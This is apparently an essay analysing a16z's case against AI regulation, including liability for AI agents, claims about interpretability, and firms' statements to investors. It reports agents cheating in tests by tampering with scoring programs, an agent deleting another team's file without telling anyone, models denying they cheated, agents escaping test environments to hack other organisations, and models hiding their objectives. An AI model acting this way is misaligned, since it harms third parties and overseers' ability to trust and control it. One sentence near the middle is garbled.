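Ramaswamy appears to reject the second claim himself. On the podcast in January 2026, he warned that Chinese models "imbued" with China's values could shape how people perceive information, and gave the Tiananmen Square protests as an example. If he is right, a developer's choices affect millions of users who had no part in those choices. His warning may be a good reason to want American open-weight models, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is a neutral tool.

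### Agents that do what nobody asked

An *agent* is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. The user sets a goal and the model works out the steps, which may include some the user would have forbidden.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave in safety tests. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

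OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to AI developers, wrote the scenarios itself, so these rates do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

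But the margins are far too small to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The agents faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference must come from the models, not their users. The low scores also show that developers can build agents that rarely cheat on these tasks. Someone suing over an agent that cheated often could use such figures as evidence that a safer design was available.

Other tests had similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. The institute believes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models. Some agents also cheat without learning it from other agents. Vaid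 (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that when agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

Users have limited ways to prevent this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that telling models not to cheat on security tasks reduced cheating but did not stop it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified them, and its automated ratings class most as negligible or minor.

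*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, and that the European Commission may open formal investigations as early as December. The Commission says it has so far only asked for information and is assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, so it is unclear whether it covers what happened during tests.

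Such behaviour is a problem for anyone who wants to hold only users responsible for AI, because many of the criminal laws Perault relies on require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, there may be no person who knew about or intended the break-in.

Lawyers are already arguing about this in California. In September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, which forbids people to access a system "knowingly and without permission". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit also relies on a law that took effect in January, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI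 acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state sued as well in November, and that OpenAI complained it was being singled out.

Supporters of use-based regulation can reasonably reply that OpenAI was running its own agents in these cases, so it was the user as well as the developer. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The same claim could fairly be made against anyone who sets an agent to work. A law that made operators legally responsible for what their agents do would cover the case without regulating models. It would work less well when a customer carefully uses another company's agent and still gets a bad result.

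People who call AI a tool can also say that a defective tool is still a tool. When a car's brakes fail, nobody thinks the car wanted to crash, and the UK institute likewise warns that cheating does not show a humanlike intention to deceive. This is a good answer to people who think a misbehaving agent must have a will of its own. But when brakes fail, we ask what the carmaker did wrong, so anyone who makes this comparison can still call AI a tool but has to give up the claim that only its users are responsible.

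In January 2026 Casado said it might make sense to discuss regulating development if someone developed a system that nobody could contain, but that nobody had shown any such risk. The escapes that summer came closer to meeting that condition. He could still answer that computer worms have spread beyond their authors' control since the 1980s, and that the companies' agents were containable but badly contained.

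### One injury with three possible causes

Suppose a hospital's allergy records disappear overnight, and the next morning a nurse gives a patient a drug that seriously injures her. An extortionist may have wiped the records with a program that a commercial chatbot helped to write, or may have used an open-weight model that a hobbyist had posted online after removing its safeguards. Or a technician may have told an AI agent to free up space on a server and leave patient files alone, but the agent deleted them anyway.

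The table shows who would probably be held responsible. The last column assumes a law that requires developers to test their models and take reasonable precautions. SB 1047 itself would not have treated this as a critical harm, because a single injury is far below the bill's threshold.

| Cause | Rules on use only | Product liability and negligence | Duty to test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist with a commercial chatbot | The extortionist | The extortionist, and perhaps the developer if a reasonable safeguard would have prevented a foreseeable attack | The extortionist, and the developer if it skipped tests or precautions |
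| Extortionist with a modified open-weight model | The extortionist, and perhaps the hobbyist | The same people; the developer can argue that someone else altered its model | The extortionist, and the developer if it never tested the model without safeguards |
| Agent that disobeyed the technician | The hospital, if anyone | The hospital if it was careless, and the developer if the agent was defective | The developer, if it skipped tests or ignored bad results |

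Rules on use work well against the extortionist if the police can find him, but if he is abroad or has no money, a law that allows his punishment may do nothing for the patient. The same rules are a poor fit for the case of the agent, because the technician gave a sensible instruction and committed no crime. The hospital might have to compensate the patient because it trusted the agent with the server, although the developer was in a much better position to know how often the agent ignored instructions.

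a16z's plan would keep injury claims alongside its rules on use, so under that plan the patient could still try to sue the developer. She would need to show that the agent was defective, and without test results that might be very difficult. A duty to test and keep records would help her prove it, and might have led the developer to fix the agent before the hospital bought it. If the agent had passed every reasonable test and the hospital had been careful, she might get nothing from anyone. A legislature could change that by making somebody pay without fault, but it would have to choose between the hospital that put the agent to work and the company that trained it.

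## How did low estimates of AI's abilities serve the case against regulation?

Punishing only users makes most sense if models cannot do much that their users did not ask for, and if what users can ask for is not very dangerous. People at a16z have often made both claims. Together, their remarks form an argument: AI cannot do some alarming thing, so the harm people fear is fiction, so AI adds little to the risks we already face, so existing law is enough.

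Different people supplied the different steps, and each step leaves something open.

| Step | Who supplied it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do the alarming thing | Andreessen: AI has no goals. Midha: models are "no different than databases" | People can do harm with a tool that has no goals, and next year's model may do what this year's cannot |
| The feared harm is fiction | Midha: safety concerns are largely science fiction | Ordinary harms, such as fraud and hacking, can still grow |
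| AI adds little risk | Casado: nobody has shown a new type of threat | A small chance of an enormous harm may justify precautions |
| Existing law is enough | Ramaswamy: building bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes | The law punishes people afterwards, if the police catch them |

Ramaswamy stated the conclusion most directly, writing in the letter to Wiener from a16z (2024) that reinforcing existing prohibitions by targeting AI brings "little marginal benefit".

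Horowitz also denied that AI is sentient, dismissing fears about it in 2024. He may be right, but SB 1047 had nothing to do with sentience. Its supporters explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that developers had to take "reasonable care" to test whether a model could cause critical harm, which a model could do without feeling anything, for example by helping someone make nerve gas. Even the part of the bill about models acting with little supervision depended only on whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it, so a court would not have had to decide whether the model wanted or felt anything.

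### Casado's case about marginal risk

Casado's article of December 2024 is the best version of the argument because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. Casado says that every computer system is already subject to policies that governments have developed over decades. He argues that governments should depart from those policies only once they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems", and he thinks the discussion so far consists mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. His example of a real marginal risk is the early internet. It brought computer worms, and it gave countries that relied on computers more than their rivals did more to lose from an attack, so defence policy had to change.

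He credits the approach to leading academics. Its fullest academic version is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues published in February 2024. They wanted anyone who claims that open-weight models are dangerous to identify the threat, say how big it is without such models, list existing defences, give evidence of the risk the models add, say how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state their assumptions. They checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that most had skipped something important.

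But Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", whereas Kapoor and his colleagues define it as the risk a model adds. Suppose swindlers steal $10 billion a year by letter and AI raises this to $15 billion. The marginal risk is $5 billion a year by the academics' definition, less whatever better defences can save, but arguably zero by Casado's, because fraud isn't new.

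Casado's version makes some sense. A law against fraud applies to the millionth fraud as much as to the first, so more of the same crime may call for more police rather than a new kind of law. But a police force that can investigate a thousand frauds a year doesn't deter much if there are a million. A large enough increase makes the old policy useless, and his definition doesn't obviously account for that.

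Casado wants "real, thorough research on marginal risk" before governments regulate, but much of that research consists of testing the newest models, which their developers control. SB 1047 would have required such tests. Casado could reply that developers already run many of them voluntarily and that a government can pay for research without threatening anyone with a lawsuit. That reply is reasonable as long as developers keep testing and publish the bad results along with the good ones.

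His examples are less convincing than his principle. One is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared misuse. Much stronger models have since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". This shows that people have raised false alarms about AI, which is a reason to discount the next alarm somewhat, but it is weak evidence about the risks of a model thousands of times larger.

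Another example is the 2024 presidential election, which many people feared deepfakes would skew. Casado says he has not seen "a single meaningful example" of this. There was at least one attempt, and it supports his argument better than the examples he chose. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Nobody has shown that the calls changed the result, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under existing rules about faked caller identification.

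He also says that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", since it already drives cars more safely than people do and diagnoses better than doctors. But driverless cars and medical software are among the most regulated uses of AI in America. California, for example, requires companies to get state permits before they can carry passengers without a driver. These uses may owe their good record partly to such rules, so that record is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

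### The black box that was "solved"

In a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI in October 2023, Andreessen claimed that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why a model gives the answers it does. Casado repeated Andreessen's sentence word for word in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), a statement for another Senate forum that December.

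The sentence supplied a missing step in the firm's case for open models. Casado argues that open-source software is safer because huge numbers of people "pore over each line, searching for flaws". This is often true of ordinary programs, which people write in languages that others can read. But nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the argument applies to open-weight models only if researchers can work out what the numbers mean. Casado says they now can, "ensuring the integrity of open source code models".

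They could not, though a field called *interpretability* attempts it. That same October, Anthropic published one of its best-known results in the field, on a toy model with one layer, when large models had dozens. The researchers trained a second program to break the toy model's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. This was a real advance, but identifying some of the parts of a toy model falls far short of explaining what a commercial model will do.

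*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a later demonstration that gives a better idea of how hard this is. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and they are hostile to a16z. In 2024 many models wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which sentences most strongly activated each part of a small model and had another AI summarise the results in English. They then prompted the small model to say which number was bigger. Some of the most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, and others with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

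Yudkowsky applauded, but pointed out that the same fix would be trivial in a five-line program that a person wrote. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have explained what every number in it meant.

By then the claim about the black box had spread. On 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, a16z and a group of allies sent him a letter opposing restrictions on open-source AI. On the black box problem, the letter said that recent advancements "have resolved this issue". Its signatories included Yann LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. McNamara, who says he also signed it, presented the letter in *Open Source AI* (2023) as a defence of transparency and security.

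The firm then sent the same claim to a committee of the House of Lords. Much of a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* is Casado's Senate text with "U.K." in place of "U.S.", though it still includes the statement that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

Researchers reacted with disbelief. Lovely reported that Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Nanda also said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Casado later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack said he had signed the letter without proofreading it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue did not matter much to him. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has written to either government to correct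 it.

Later research has not supported the claim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), written by a large group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and elsewhere, reviews at length what the field still cannot do. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that models' opacity keeps them out of some financial and safety-critical work, and that it is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. That obstacle would presumably have eased if anyone had solved the problem in 2023. Nanda was still calling models "mysterious black boxes" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current methods will ever give highly reliable safety checks on superintelligent systems, though he still thinks they are worth having.

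The same Senate statements promised vast gains from AI. Casado wrote that it would "transform all sectors of the economy" and create industries and jobs "in ways we cannot yet anticipate". He also warned that America might fall behind China in "cybersecurity, intelligence operations, and modern warfare". These claims may all be true, but if nobody can anticipate AI's economic effects, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about the limits of its usefulness to criminals. It is also reasonable to worry about a technology that could decide wars.

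### How have the claims held up?

Some of the firm's claims have held up much better than its claim about black boxes. Midha said in June 2024 that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale without changing their methods. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency said that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

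So Midha's description was still roughly right almost two and a half years later, which is a long time in AI. Whether it supports his conclusion is a separate question. A company that loses its customers' records is no better off because the attackers used a familiar method. The agency's advice supports his conclusion a little, since it is aimed at potential victims and not at developers. But some of the attackers were using illicitly resold access to commercial models, and developers are well placed to detect and cut off resold accounts. They can do nothing about the cheap open models that the attackers also used.

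Claims about what models could never do have held up less well. a16z's *Featured Episodes* includes a conversation between Casado and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, titled "Why LLMs Can’t Discover New Science". That was Misra's view, and the firm also hosted Nathan Labenz, who thought people were asking the wrong question about whether AI was slowing down. The title would seem strange on an episode made now, since AI systems resolved a long list of open problems in mathematics in 2026.

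When Casado made his StarCraft comparison on the firm's podcast in August 2026, he was talking about economic value, not danger. According to the Chinese transcript from 华尔街见闻, he reasoned that the combined salaries of every postdoctoral researcher who had worked on these problems would not be very large. He took this to mean that there had never been much demand for the answers, so finding them did not show that AI could do work that is in demand. He was also unsurprised that AI does well in a field built almost entirely on axioms, where the solution is often a technique from a distant branch that specialists in the problem didn't know. He stressed that he was speaking as an outsider.

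Casado's argument is reasonable as a point about economics, since many theorems have never earned anyone money. It fails as an argument about risk, because a mathematician's pay is a poor guide to what a result is worth to a thief. Cryptography is also mathematics, and researchers who look for weaknesses in ciphers are not especially well paid. Yet the cipher weaknesses that turned up in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led the NSA to ask for a pause in the research.

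Casado could say that those weaknesses are not the new class of risk he asked for in 2024, since people have been breaking ciphers for centuries and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. But his definition also depends on whether the risk requires a paradigmatic shift in policy, and the American government at least acted as though the risk was new, since it had not tried to hold back private cryptography research like this for decades.

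In that August conversation Casado also admitted to a mistake. He said he had been right that AI would not rapidly improve itself out of human control, but he had not foreseen that companies could keep investing so heavily and that the models would keep improving as a result. He no longer tries to predict the limits of a model that costs $20 billion to make. His admission removes the first step of the argument, because someone who cannot predict what a model will be able to do cannot rule out a particular harm.

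Perhaps for this reason, people at the firm now rely less on claims about what AI cannot do. According to a16z, Steven Sinofsky, a board partner who used to run Microsoft's Windows business, argued in 2026 that the words people use for AI's failures make it harder to understand what is happening. The firm titled an interview with him "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), Andreessen attributes many common fears to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. A person can hold both views and still think AI is extremely capable.

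### Sceptics who want rules

Many of the people with the lowest estimates of AI's abilities want more regulation, which suggests that low estimates don't naturally lead people to oppose it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". They think models string together likely words without understanding them. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on the most powerful AI, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected that it was full of hype about imaginary digital minds. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote.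 Andreessen would agree that accountability doesn't lie with the artifacts, but Midha wanted zero liability for the builders.

Bender has kept to this position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock the idea of thinking machines and call for transparency, accountability and stronger protection for workers and personal data. Gebru goes further in some ways. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argues that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because its makers never specify what it is for. The paper says engineers should build systems for defined tasks instead. A law based on this argument would hurt a16z's investments much more than SB 1047 would have.

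These views are consistent, because an unreliable program endangers a hospital that trusts it to do what the salesman promised. Low ability makes AI less likely to help design a weapon but more likely to wrongly cut off somebody's benefits. The mathematical work models did in 2026 makes it hard to keep treating them as machines for producing plausible text, but Bender's case for holding companies responsible doesn't depend on her being right about that.

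Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to a16z. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when they work. The two expect people to remain in control, reject policies built around superintelligence, and oppose attempts to stop the spread of open models. They have also argued that safety is not a property of a model, because the same email can be marketing or phishing depending on who sends it. Low estimates of AI can therefore support part of the firm's case, the claim that most defences belong close to where people use AI.

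They do not conclude that developers should be left alone. In July 2025 Narayanan joined Fei-Fei Li, Dawn Song and others in an article in *Science* which recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency from the big developers and track harms afterwards. Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had complained of "a madness about AI regulation" on stage with Casado in December 2024. She said Congress had considered 120 AI proposals in a year and the states another 600. But she was objecting to hasty, piecemeal bills, and Brice reported that her own proposal asked for more openness about how companies design and develop models. Casado said at the same event that making developers liable was "maybe" worth doing with AI, but that it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

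People who rate AI's abilities highly can also oppose regulation. Andreessen's 2023 essay puts AI on a par with electricity and still opposes regulating it. You can infer little about what laws someone wants from how capable they think AI is. You also have to know whom they trust, and whom they expect to pay when something goes wrong.

### Did they believe it?

a16z clearly has a motive to play down AI's abilities, and Casado acknowledged as much at the event with Song: "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?" He added that he should be a voice in the debate and not drive it, but that he had been driving it over SB 1047. His admission doesn't show that the firm is lying about AI's abilities, since most biased people believe what they say.

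Evidence that someone chose a claim for its usefulness without believing it could include an internal message contradicting it, a confidential forecast assuming the opposite, or a colleague's account of hearing the person admit it. No such evidence has come to light for any of the claims here. Repeating a claim after conceding that it was false would also suggest insincerity. The closest case is Casado, who, Lovely reports, still had the letter to Biden pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after retracting the claim about black boxes. That looks bad, but he may simply have liked the rest of the letter.

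Two other explanations for that claim are that the firm believed somebody else's hype and that it lied. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested the first in *EIS XIII* in May 2024. He thought Anthropic had been overselling its interpretability research and that this seemed to have led to the claim. The dates fit his explanation, since Anthropic's paper on the toy model came out the same month as Andreessen's statement. Readers objected that Anthropic's researchers had said clearly how much remained to be done, and one concluded that a16z was telling "bald faced lies to major governments".

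Carelessness seems to me-too documents like these at least as good an explanation.

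## What do the same firms tell investors, and do the messages conflict?

The forecasts a16z gives its investors could show whether it believes its own low estimates of AI, but they are mostly secret. The firm raises its funds privately, from institutions such as pension funds and universities, and does not have to publish what it tells them. Outsiders can read only what the partners write when a fund closes and what they say in interviews. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose much more, and two large AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, did so in 2026.

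### What a16z says about its own funds

In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) began his explanation of the $15 billion a16z had just raised with the belief that the best thing a society can do for someone is to "give them a chance". Later that year, the firm announced the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, which will invest in the hardware that AI runs on, and made much stronger claims about AI. It wrote that "Machine intelligence is going vertical" and that demand for AI's work is rising by orders of magnitude. Hardware suppliers are used to growing by at most 20% to 30% a year, and the firm thinks they now need triple-digit growth. Horowitz and Casado were among the five partners who put their names to the launch, according to The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*.

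The same announcement calls AI "the strongest tool ever developed", so a16z uses the word "tool" with both legislators and everyone else. But that description makes a law on AI sound much more reasonable than a law on an ordinary tool like a hammer.

Horowitz went further in February 2026, in the same interview with The Innermost Loop in which he said that AI is math. The interview was public and not a pitch to investors, but his claims were as bullish as a pitch. He complained that an AI can't get a credit card or a bank account because "You have to be a human for everything". He predicted that AI "will be a full-out economic actor" and that new banks built on cryptocurrency will serve it. a16z has funded such a bank, so he was also promoting an investment. When the interviewer asked whether the firm had a strategy for a world in which AI solves entire sciences, Horowitz answered, "I think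 we may not be needed at that point."

### What AI developers tell their shareholders

Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's earnings call on 30 July 2025 that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He said that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every way, was "now in sight". In a public letter the same day, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns". Twelve days earlier, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. He said it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope" of the EU's AI Act.

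SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, filed for its share offering that May. It told investors that its businesses could compete for markets worth $28.5 trillion, of which AI makes up 93%, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, defines AI as "advanced computational technologies and systems" that let machines make critical decisions and "function with growing autonomy". It also describes Macrohard, a project meant to create "a fully AI-operated software company". The definition treats AI as both computation and increasingly autonomous, and these descriptions don't contradict each other.

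Using SpaceX's filing to accuse a16z of inconsistency would be unfair, because a16z is an investor in SpaceX but did not write the filing, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported SB 1047.

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's risk factors run to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 when Meta went public.

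Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a worry it says some of its own staff share. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

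It also discloses that four of its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the filing's warnings too mild. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. That is awkward for a company that called for a global pause on AI development in June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic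 warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

### Five pairs of statements

The table gives the speakers and dates for each pair of remarks, because putting one partner's remark next to another's from two years later can easily make a firm look dishonest.

| Firm | About AI's prospects | About policy | Speakers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | AI "will be a full-out economic actor" | Regulating models is "just regulating math" | Horowitz both times, in one interview, February 2026 |
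| a16z | A podcast episode titled "Building an AI Physicist" | Models are "no different than databases or other tools" | Midha both times, 2025 and June 2024 |
| a16z | "Machine intelligence is going vertical" | Nobody has shown a risk that would justify regulating development | The firm, with Casado among five named partners, later in 2026; Casado alone, January 2026 |
| Meta | Superintelligence is "now in sight" | The EU's code for developers goes too far | Zuckerberg and Kaplan, twelve days apart, July 2025 |
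| Anthropic | Its business depends on models that improve models | The world should pause AI development | The company both times, October and June 2026 |

Midha made the remark about databases in the interview a16z published opposing SB 1047. The "AI physicist" is the project of Periodic Labs, a startup that a16z invested in, and he interviewed its founders for the firm's podcast. The phrase "AI physicist" is from a headline he may not have written. He has since left a16z.

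### Can the firms believe both?

Andreessen's distinction between intelligence and will is consistent with the Machine Age Fund, since investors can make a fortune from a machine that has no will. But it does little to support his case against regulation, because a machine without a will can still do harm. If Anthropic is right about its four models, they had no aims beyond their assigned tasks, yet they broke into real computers and took people's passwords.

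Something can also do enormous good without being able to cause a catastrophe. Vaccines, for example, have saved hundreds of millions of lives but can't be used to conquer a country. Meta therefore did not contradict itself, and in any case Kaplan had objected to the terms of one code and did not say that AI was weak. There is no contradiction in a16z's fund announcement either, because rising demand for AI doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. However, the argument gets weaker as the claimed abilities get more general. Unlike a vaccine, which does one thing, the superintelligence Zuckerberg described would surpass people at everything, presumably including designing weapons, and he himself expected it to raise new safety problems.

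Midha's best defense is the difference between present and future models. The models of June 2024 were much weaker than those of late 2025, so he could have thought that the earlier ones were like databases and that the later ones might become physicists. But SB 1047 was about future models, so his forecast as an investor was more relevant to it than his comparison with databases. Someone who expects to fund an AI physicist within a couple of years can still oppose the bill, but needs an argument other than that comparison.

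People at the same firm can also disagree. Midha's remarks about databases and Horowitz's about economic actors came twenty months apart, and one of the two men no longer works at the firm. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but a weaker defence of the lobbying. The firm published Midha's interview on its own website to get people to phone their legislators, so any partners who thought he was wrong about what models are still let his argument reach those legislators.

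None of these explanations fully reconciles Horowitz's two statements, since he made both himself on the same day. An AI can be both math and an economic actor, as programs that trade shares already are. But calling AI an economic actor is a problem for a16z's main policy, which is that the law should punish whoever misuses a model. Banks ask for a customer's identity partly so that someone is responsible for what happens in the account. If an AI holds its own account, it isn't obvious who the user is. If a person is always responsible for the account, the AI is a convenient way for that person to spend money, and "full-out economic actor" was an exaggeration.

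Horowitz could reply that lawmakers should regulate the bank. He said that the bank his firm funded handles the anti-money-laundering checks that AI agents need, so he doesn't expect the agents to operate without rules. A rule for the bank would be use-based and consistent with his other statements, but it would work only for harms that go through a bank.

Anthropic has the most familiar excuse. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company is willing to slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. That position is coherent, since a country can want a disarmament treaty and keep building missiles until the others sign. But a company with no intention of stopping would say the same thing, and it is hard to tell from the prospectus which is true of Anthropic.

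### What the law does about false statements

The law probably explains some of the difference between the two kinds of statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact that investors needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If the company misled them wilfully, it may have committed a crime. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

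The law also explains some of the strange contents of Anthropic's prospectus. A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook's shareholders sued on this theory because the company had warned that its users' data might be misused after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. In 2023 a federal appeals court let that part of the case proceed. A lawyer who had read that decision would not have let Anthropic warn that models might break into computers without disclosing that four models already had.

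Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and they have punished firms for it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used AI to pick investments based on their personal data. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

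In a more extreme case, prosecutors brought criminal fraud charges against Albert Saniger in April 2025. He had raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were typing in the orders.

All these cases concern facts that somebody could check at the time, such as how many orders a human had to take. Nobody in them got into trouble for predicting that AI would transform the economy. Courts generally treat vague enthusiasm as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on, and "the strongest tool ever developed" would almost certainly qualify. An opinion is riskier if the speaker doesn't hold it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if the opinion is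 insincere, or if it is misleading because it leaves out facts. Private funds like a16z's are exempt from the rules on public offerings, but defrauding their investors is still illegal.

The law restricts political campaigning much less. In the 1950s a group of American railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers, and disguised it as the work of independent citizens' groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in 1961, holding that the antitrust laws don't apply to attempts, even deceptive ones, to influence legislation.

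Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, and a listed company like Meta can be liable if it misleads its shareholders while talking to politicians. But a16z has no public shareholders, and statements on a podcast are not made under oath. Andreessen took very little legal risk when he told a Senate forum in 2023 that the black-box problem had been solved. If Anthropic had made the same claim in its prospectus, its investors would have had grounds to sue.

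Filings aren't necessarily more honest than lobbying. Risk factors "are designed to inform investors" but also to shield companies from lawsuits, as Wang (2026) explained in a Reuters article on SpaceX, whose filing was much more cautious than Musk's public promises. Listing a danger gives a company legal protection, and listing even a remote one rarely hurts it. So a warning in a filing that AI might destroy humanity is weaker evidence than it sounds. Admissions about what has already happened are better evidence, because they describe facts that the company had a commercial reason to leave out if it could.

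### Are the warnings marketing?

a16z and its allies make the opposite accusation, that the companies warning about AI are the ones misleading the public. Andreessen's 2023 essay borrows a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle about American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol on Sundays. Andreessen puts the heads of AI companies among the bootleggers, because they would make more money if regulation protected a few approved firms from startups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, while the Baptists wonder what went wrong. Midha applied the idea to SB 1047, which he called "blatant regulatory capture".

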